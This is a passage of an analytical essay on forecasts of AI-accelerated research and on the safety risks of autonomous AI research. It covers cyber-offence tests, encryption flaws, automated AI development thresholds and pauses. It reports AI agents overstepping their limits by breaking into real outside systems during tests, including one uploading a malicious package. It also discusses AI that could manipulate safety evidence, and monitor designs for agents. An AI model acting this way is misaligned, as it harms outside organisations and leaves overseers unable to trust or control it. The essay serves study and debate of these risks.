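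Amodei has kept to the forecast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, though he now wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November 2026 he added that "all we have are early results" and that trials will still take time, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*

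MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, averaged over all fields. The decade would start when AI does as much of the thinking in research as people do, which they expect within 20 years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, because each year the same computing power can run ten times as many equally capable models and the available computing power grows 2.5-fold.

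If human research effort kept growing by 4% a year, the next century of progress would take roughly 1,260 times this year's effort. Fitting that progress into ten years would take an average of about 126 times this year's effort each year. If effort rose steadily from its present level, it would have to end several hundred times higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to grow at least 600-fold. In their cautious scenario, it grows ten million-fold.

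MacAskill and Moorhouse have since turned to physical production, which their original argument covered only briefly. Forethought has published both pieces: MacAskill discusses robots that build more robots in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, and Moorhouse interviews the researcher Damon Binder on the same subject in *How fast is post AGI growth*.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, is far more cautious. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. For example, if AI makes 5% of the economy's work 13% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.65%. The result depends heavily on the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel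 used the same formula and reached a very different conclusion.

Acemoglu's figure leaves out science because, in his words quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, large advances of this kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". According to MIT Sloan, he names only two changes that would considerably change his estimate: AI affecting more tasks, and AI becoming better at discovering things such as new materials and drugs. In posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he grants that current models have impressive capabilities but suspects that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

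In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology. They expect these changes to take longest where mistakes can hurt people, which includes most of medicine. They later argued, more pessimistically, that AI could slow science.

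The forecasts are easier to compare as multiples of the pace of research before AI. A value of 10 means that each year brings as much progress as a decade did at that pace.

| Forecast | Subject | Start of the period | Years of earlier progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | When powerful AI exists | 5 to 20 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | All technology, on average | When AI matches human research effort | 10 or more |
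| Acemoglu | The economy, without new science | 2024 | About 1.07 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The economy and society | Already under way | No figure; change over decades |

The figure for Acemoglu assumes that productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year. Agrawal and colleagues, who take a middle position, would call AI transformational even if it only doubled economic growth from 2% to 4%, which is a value of 2.

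Amodei and Acemoglu disagree mostly about dates. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast ends in 2034, so both could be right if powerful AI arrived in 2033. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei thinks powerful AI is likely within a year or two if current trends continue.

Amodei agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about the size of the acceleration but not about which fields it will happen in. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect medicine to lag, and argue that the world could see a century of progress in a decade even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. That makes Amodei's forecast bolder. Theirs is less impressive than it sounds, because a century's worth of theorems wouldn't make up for missing a century of inventions. Their own list of what the last century produced includes penicillin, jet aircraft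 and solar power, all of which people had to build and test.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Amodei about how large the acceleration could be. So does the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that institutions and laws will hold progress back more than Amodei thinks.

### Ways to loosen the physical bottlenecks

Amodei's tenfold acceleration is also well above his own company's scenario for laboratory fields, in which AI does everything except hands-on work and research speeds up by a factor of 3 to 4. The formula that gives 3.3 for those fields gives 10 only if each hour of hands-on work also becomes about six times as productive.

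Laboratories could run more experiments in parallel, but that doesn't save time when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a new therapy takes six rounds of experiments, each lasting six months. A thousand laboratories could develop a thousand therapies at once, but the first would still take three years. This explains why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the average pace is the same. Existing laboratories could add experiments within months if they had the money, but training technicians and equipping new buildings would probably take several years.

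Better-chosen experiments yield more information each, so fewer are needed, but only down to a mathematical limit. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of remaining explanations, so telling 1,000 equally likely ones apart takes at least ten tests, however well they are chosen. If existing data rule out 900 of them, seven tests can be enough. An instrument that distinguishes 1,000 outcomes could in principle tell all 1,000 explanations apart in one measurement, and Amodei's hopes for biology rest largely on new tools for measuring and altering cells. Software for choosing experiments can spread in months, but a new instrument usually takes years to develop.

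Simulations could replace some measurements entirely. Amodei suggests using them to predict whether a drug is toxic, to choose doses, and to replace the patients who would otherwise get a placebo. Rentosertib's phase III trial needs more than two years to recruit its patients. If half of them would get the placebo, a simulated control group could save about a year. But the patients whose records went into the simulation may differ from those in the trial, a problem that random assignment is meant to prevent. Researchers would have to compare simulated control groups with real ones in several trials before relying on the simulation, so any time savings would have to wait until those trials finished.

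Some systems are also hard to simulate because they are chaotic. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, starting with measurements a thousand times as precise extends the forecast by only 20 days.

Robots could take over the hands-on work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government data on what 402 industries buy from each other to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Output would double about once a year if the economy reinvested nearly everything it produced, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. The first steps would be slower because today's factories make few robots. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. That is plenty for science, since MacAskill and Moorhouse count about ten million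 researchers in the world.

Binder assumes an AI that can do any remote job as well as a person and can therefore also operate a robot. He acknowledges that current systems aren't close to this. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people whose work had been automated could move to that task. Moving people this way would work less well in a laboratory if the remaining task took years of training. Growth is currently much slower than in Binder's scenario. *The industrial explosion* reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take 60 years, compared with ten years if the stock doubled every year.

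New approval rules could shorten the last stage. Amodei writes that a drug typically spends 7 to 8 years in the regulatory pipeline, and that AI will overload it unless regulators prepare. If an agency can review 100 drugs a year and receives 200, after three years a new application would wait three years for review.

More effective drugs could be tested in smaller trials, because larger effects are easier to detect. But the need to check safety limits this gain. However well a drug works, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Regulators can accept more uncertainty in an emergency, and approved covid vaccines within nine months. Outside emergencies, Congress can take several years to act, Amodei notes, and agencies would still need evidence that the new methods work.

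### What could still hold the pace down

Some waiting will remain even if all of this succeeds. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get from start to finish in about a year. That is plausible for an infection that runs its course in weeks, but in rentosertib's two main trials, treatment alone takes 64 weeks if one trial follows the other. Amodei also thinks a compressed century might bring a human lifespan of 150 years, which nobody could confirm within a decade. Researchers would have to rely on a marker of ageing, which would itself take a long time to validate. His forecast is therefore much more believable for infections than for diseases that develop over decades.

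Computing power and energy could also run short. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to reach limits on electrical power within a decade, after growing another 10,000-fold. Running the models also takes electricity. Computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year increases 39-fold in four years, while electricity generation only doubles in that time, even in Binder's boom. More efficient chips and a larger share of the world's electricity would have to make up the difference. However, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year in the cautious scenario, which already assumes that training runs stop growing and other improvements slow down.

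Falling returns to ideas are a smaller problem for the forecast than they seem. The 600-fold increase already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Large numbers of researchers also duplicate each other's work, but even if doubling the effort in a given year produced only 1.4 times the results, a century of progress in a decade would need about a 25,000-fold increase in effort, which is still far below a ten-million-fold increase.

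A shortage of experiments is more serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for it by assuming that a century of progress in a decade takes ten times as much additional thinking, or a 10,000-fold increase in all. This works only if enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and bench work makes up 40% of research, even unlimited thinking at no cost makes research only 6.25 times as productive. The rest of the ten million-fold increase adds nothing unless bench work improves as well.

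People also need time to absorb results. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Doctors would have to learn about ten years' worth of new treatments every year, and companies would have to redesign products that were already out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that AI use is growing rapidly but most US firms use it little or not at all.

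Binder expects adoption to take a few years at most, because a company could take on an AI worker much as it hires a skilled employee. Amodei adds that medicine is unusual in that people generally do use new drugs once regulators approve them. Both points are partly persuasive, but a researcher would still have to understand a result before choosing the next question. If AI chooses the questions too, the time people need to understand results matters less for the pace of discovery, though it still affects how soon anyone benefits.

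### What would settle the disagreement

Most of the disagreement comes down to three assumptions, the most important of which is how well thinking can replace experiments. Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse can be right only if it replaces them much better than an elasticity of 0.5 allows, or if robots supply the experiments. Phase II trials offer a good test, because drugs usually fail there when researchers have misunderstood the disease. If AI improves that understanding, the success rate should rise well above the usual 29%. About 20 completed trials, twice as many as Jayatunga and colleagues had, would probably be enough to detect a doubling of that rate.

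Forecasters also differ on whether institutions will speed up when there is more to approve and adopt. Clinical development has been getting slower, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If a regulator accepted a simulated control group in a large trial for a common disease, that would be early evidence for Amodei's view. A fall in total development time across many drugs would be stronger evidence, since companies can always find one exceptional case.

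The remaining assumption is about when AI will be able to carry out whole research projects. The most informative evidence would be how often an AI system takes a project from a question to a verified result without human direction, especially outside mathematics and computing. Productivity statistics are a poor early test because discoveries can take years to reach production. A battery material that AI discovers in 2027 could easily take until the 2030s to reach a factory. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on US productivity has been small so far, but even Amodei's forecast doesn't imply a large effect yet.

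## How the risks change as AI moves from tool to independent researcher

The share of a project that AI does on its own also matters for safety, because it determines how much of the work a person gets to check.

### From tool to autonomous research

In any project, someone has to choose the question, choose the steps and decide what to do with the result. AI systems differ in how many of these decisions they take over:

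| System | Who chooses the question | Who chooses the steps | Who decides how to use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Biologists | Biologists | Biologists |
| AlphaEvolve | Researchers, who also write the test | AlphaEvolve | Researchers |
| Claude, nine-loop amplitude | Physicists | Claude | Physicists |
| Robin | FutureHouse chose the disease, Robin the mechanism | Mostly Robin | FutureHouse |
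| Claude, BootLoops | Claude, with specialists steering | Claude | Schwartz and the specialists |
| An AI that builds its own successor (hypothetical) | AI | AI | AI |

So far, AI has mostly taken over choosing the steps in research. People still decide what to do with the result in nearly every case, and that decision matters most for safety, because a wrong or dangerous result does no harm until someone acts on it. This is most likely to change at AI companies, because their agents already write more than employees have time to read.

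Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work moved along this scale. Its staff first copied short pieces of code from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files, and now use agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The company gives no date for the next stage, a model that builds and trains its successor.

METR (2026) judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR's tasks weren't hard enough to show the model's upper limit, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

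### Less time to prepare

Some risks grow even if AI remains a tool. Faster research produces dangerous knowledge sooner, along with useful knowledge, and governments, companies and hospitals may not prepare any faster.

Suppose that without AI, someone would discover how to carry out a certain attack in 12 years. A defence needs four years of research and then two years to install everywhere. If AI speeds up both kinds of research by a factor of s, but not installation, the attack becomes possible after 12/s years and the defence is in place after 4/s + 2 years.

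| Research acceleration (s) | Attack possible after | Defence in place after | Defence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 years | 6 years | 6 years early |
| 2 | 6 years | 4 years | 2 years early |
| 4 | 3 years | 3 years | just in time |
| 8 | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year late |

AI helps attackers and defenders equally in this example, but above a factor of 4 the defence arrives too late. If the attack is a years away, the defence needs d years of research and installation takes D years, the defence arrives in time only if

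s ≤ (a − d)/D

Cutting installation from two years to one would raise the limit from 4 to 8. Installing defences quickly can therefore matter as much as inventing them quickly.

### Weaknesses in encryption

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other applied to a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

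The next findings did concern encryption in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two US government notices of 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat to the encryption that protects sensitive information.

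Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. The official post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, don't have them. The companies didn't name any algorithm in the statement and are withholding their methods.

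The two government notices could both be right, even though they seem to disagree. An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message now and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical. A message that has to stay secret for ten years therefore needs sound encryption ten years before the attack becomes practical, so a weakness that poses no danger to today's card payments could still matter a great deal for state secrets.

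Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others can probably find them too. Outsiders can't judge how serious the findings are, but the companies seem to take them seriously, since both have moved up the switch to post-quantum encryption in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

### Attacks on computer networks

Tests of hacking ability also show rapid change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders reviewed its security and didn't plant any way in.

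GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network in all 12 tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

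The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The test therefore shows what the model can do under favourable conditions, and doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

Models are still improving quickly. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's older test network, which had weaker defences, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

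Irregular, another evaluator, found large but uneven gains in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers models that can attack many well-defended systems in new ways without human help. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

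### Evidence from biology

The evidence in biology is more mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from language models. The models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This fits other evidence that AI speeds up hands-on work much less than desk work.

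A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. Suppose 5% of novices would complete all the tasks without AI. With about 76 people in each group, AI would have to raise that share to nearly 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are more than a year behind the best ones now.

Later assessments are less reassuring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapons. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

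Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for these thresholds would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

These judgments are consistent with the trial. A company can treat a model as dangerous because it can't rule the danger out, whereas the trial tested whether beginners measurably benefited. A trial of current models that included participants with some training would be much more informative about the present risk.

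### Do the risks follow the acceleration?

The first serious warnings have come from cryptography and network security, where a computer can quickly test whether an attack works. But risks may not appear in the same order as useful results, so laboratory fields won't necessarily come last.

Research can speed up enormously without creating much danger, so its pace is a reasonable but imperfect guide to when AI makes new attacks possible. Mathematics has probably accelerated more than any other science, and very few of its theorems could be used to hurt anyone. Cryptography is an exception because knowing about a weakness can be most of what an attacker needs.

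The guess is also too reassuring about biology. New drugs arrive slowly partly because of trials and regulatory review, which an attacker can skip, so we can infer little about biological risk from the slow progress of AI-discovered drugs. The difficulty of hands-on laboratory work is a better reason for reassurance because it hinders both drug developers and attackers, but it becomes a weaker reason as laboratories automate.

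Risks that arrive later can be worse than those that arrive first, and so can deserve more attention. A software company can sometimes send its customers a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even in an emergency. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of covid-19.

### Errors and results that nobody understands

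Autonomous research adds problems that speed alone doesn't cause. For example, an agent's unnoticed errors can carry over from one project to the next.

Suppose an agent carries out ten projects, each relying on the one before, and each has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error. The chance that the last result depends on at least one error is 40%. If a person checks every project and catches 80% of serious errors, the chance falls to about 10%. Ten separate projects would contain as many errors on average, but each error would spoil only one result.

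Automatic checks can replace some of this human review, depending on the type of result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that a complete attack on a cipher is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it works. A claim that an attack is somewhat faster than earlier ones is harder to verify. A formal proof helps, but experts still have to check exactly what it states.

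A correct result that nobody understands may be harmless in a library of theorems, but it becomes more dangerous when people rely on it to make decisions. For example, an engineer who doesn't know why a design works may not be able to predict when it will fail.

The hardest case is research on AI safety. Anthropic's policy discusses a future in which AI systems do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. If those systems could also deceive people, the company would have to consider that they might have manipulated the evidence. A human reviewer who couldn't follow the analysis would have trouble noticing.

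### When models broke into real systems

An agent trying to finish a task may also do something its users never wanted. Several companies reported this in the summer of 2026.

In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted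 evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

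People had asked Anthropic's models to attack something and had given them false information about where they were, so the incidents don't suggest that a model analysing battery data would start breaking into computers. But current models can apparently keep pursuing a task even when the evidence shows that its assumptions are wrong. A research agent could face a similar choice if it needed restricted data and had to decide whether the restriction was a mistake.

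Four companies reported such cases, so a flaw in one company's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But we can't tell how often this happens without knowing how many comparable tests were run. Four incidents in 100 tests would be alarming, while four in a million would suggest that models nearly always stay within their limits when the set-up fails.

### A threshold for AI that improves AI

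When AI helps build its successor, every other risk in this section can arrive sooner. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had all addressed such dangers in their safety policies by early 2025.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for it, which the company will consider met in either of two situations:

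1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the earlier rate, and automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase.

The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. "Twice" that rate means two years' progress in one. If computing power and software each used to improve threefold a year, training became 9 times as effective each year. At twice that rate, it would become 81 times as effective each year (9 × 9).

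Doubling each researcher's productivity wouldn't be enough. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean either.

METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which puts the company very close to its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

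Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and reports that the company said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. According to Brinsa, METR thought Anthropic's August report would have been more informative if it had described the speedup as roughly twofold instead of less than twofold.

A speedup of 1.9 times is about as dangerous as one of 2.1 times, and METR can't measure precisely enough to tell them apart. A company that waits until it is sure it has crossed a threshold of 2 may already be well past it. If confirming a doubling takes a year of data, the models will have made two years of progress at the old rate by then. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by also counting a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

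METR had also reviewed the company's February report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but considered the report's evidence inadequate. METR found its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation more persuasive. It also objected that the report's argument left out how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it.

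Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training models. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. It also plans to publish risk reports with outside review. It recommends that every leading developer be able to protect its models from the best-funded attackers and from its own executives. But it won't promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone, because it fears that developers with weaker protections would then determine the pace of AI development.

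CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR's access to Anthropic was a large improvement, but it was also voluntary. *When AI Builds AI* also warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

### When faster research makes people safer

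Faster research can also help against the many dangers that don't come from research, such as natural viruses. AI can speed up vaccine development without making a virus evolve faster. Suppose a vaccine takes eight months to develop and test and four months to manufacture and distribute. If AI halves the first stage, people get protection after eight months instead of twelve.

The weaknesses AI found in encryption already existed, and a hostile government could have discovered them without telling anyone. Once defenders know about a weakness, they can replace the encryption that contains it.

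Willison (2026) quotes Green's argument that this is an excellent time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its public-key encryption and can test the new algorithms before relying on them. Green acknowledges that the argument fails if AI eventually breaks all the mathematical problems on which such encryption could be based.

AI can also speed up research on making AI safe. Whether this reduces the risk depends on how much it speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away and a reliable way to control it is two years away. If AI triples the pace of capabilities research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the capability arrives after 12 months and the control method after 16, so the control method no longer comes first.

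AI could plausibly speed up research on making models more capable more than research on making them safe, because it helps most when a computer can score the result. Benchmarks can score a model's programming, but it's much harder to score whether the model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. Faster research lowers the risk only if protective work reaches the people who need it before the danger does.

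### Giving defenders a head start

One response is to let defenders use new capabilities first. In the earlier example, with research going eight times as fast, the defence arrived a year late. If defenders could start a year before attackers, it would arrive just in time.

OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but initially limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Deciding whom to trust is difficult because too small a group leaves most defenders without the benefit, while each additional member is another possible source of leaks.

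Flaws also have to be fixed after they are found. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August 2026 of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". The group named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Many such organisations have old equipment and few security staff, so paying to install known fixes may protect them more than finding additional flaws.

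Anthropic and OpenAI's plan to replace their own encryption shows how much faster installation can be when an organisation prioritises it. But both are wealthy software companies with capable AI agents, and a hospital that has to keep its machines running during the change will probably take longer.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggests avoiding agents for much of this work. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data. Another would answer questions by weighing the predictions of those theories:

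P(answer | data) = sum over theories of P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

For example, suppose that, given the data, one theory of a battery has a 70% probability of being right and a rival theory has 30%. A new electrolyte has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 cycles if the first theory is right, and a 20% chance if the second is. The system would report an overall chance of 69%, and a researcher would decide whether to build the battery.

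A system of this kind has no task to finish, so it should be much less likely to break into a computer to finish one. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it to supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

The design doesn't prevent misuse, since a person could still ask for dangerous knowledge. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having software carry out the answers. Developers would have to control both the questions and the tools connected to the system.

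It would also give up some speed. If people choose every step, their attention again limits how fast the work goes, and a company using agents might get results sooner. The delay would matter little where experiments already take months, and most in AI research, where avoiding autonomous agents would probably do the most for safety. The 2025 paper proposes a design, and no one has yet shown that a full system would be both useful and reliably free of goals.

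### Keeping results secret

Companies can also withhold dangerous findings, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the encryption weaknesses. Both companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and are adding safeguards meant to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery. In tests during 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cybersecurity tasks. The AI Security Institute later found narrower gaps, but those results run only to February 2026 and don't cover the large jumps since then. If the gap is still similar, secrecy may last less than a year, which could be enough time for the two companies to replace their encryption but not for everyone else.

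Secrecy also prevents independent experts from checking the findings or helping to work out which systems need attention first. The Rupture Brief warns that knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails is becoming exclusive to two companies and the officials they consult. Publishing the general warning while withholding the methods is a sensible compromise for a few months, but organisations need enough detail to know what to replace.

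The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement, which cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument is strongest when several groups are close to the same result. If one company were years ahead, its research could create a danger that nobody else would have created soon.

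### Slowing AI development

Amodei wants to gain time by slowing the feedback loop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes legislation that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The legislation would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training.

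A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days costs

delay = W × (1 − 1/g)

| Speed with the new model, compared with the old one (g) | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 45 days |

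Anthropic is trying the 14-day version as an experiment. The formula suggests that such rules are useful because they slow research only slightly while new models add little to it, and slow it more as the feedback loop gets stronger. They also give testers time to find problems before a model has influenced its successor, which may be worth more than the delay.

Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Two likely reasons are that the company's smaller-scale research continues and that its competitors haven't stopped.

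The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but even if it is five times too low, the delay gains about two weeks. Six weeks of work on security could still be valuable, because Anthropic gains that time for its own safeguards even if the rest of the world gains almost none.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. Christiano wants a much longer pause, lasting until alignment and security are in a much better state. Amodei opposes a general pause.

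How long a pause in AI training delays new capabilities depends on who joins it. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops alone for a year, the next company catches up after three months, and the other nine months add no delay. If every company able to train the most capable models stops, the pause can delay further advances by up to a year, less if smaller experiments continue to produce progress. Governments would need a way to verify that nobody was training in secret, and would have to accept that some medicines and other useful discoveries would also be delayed.
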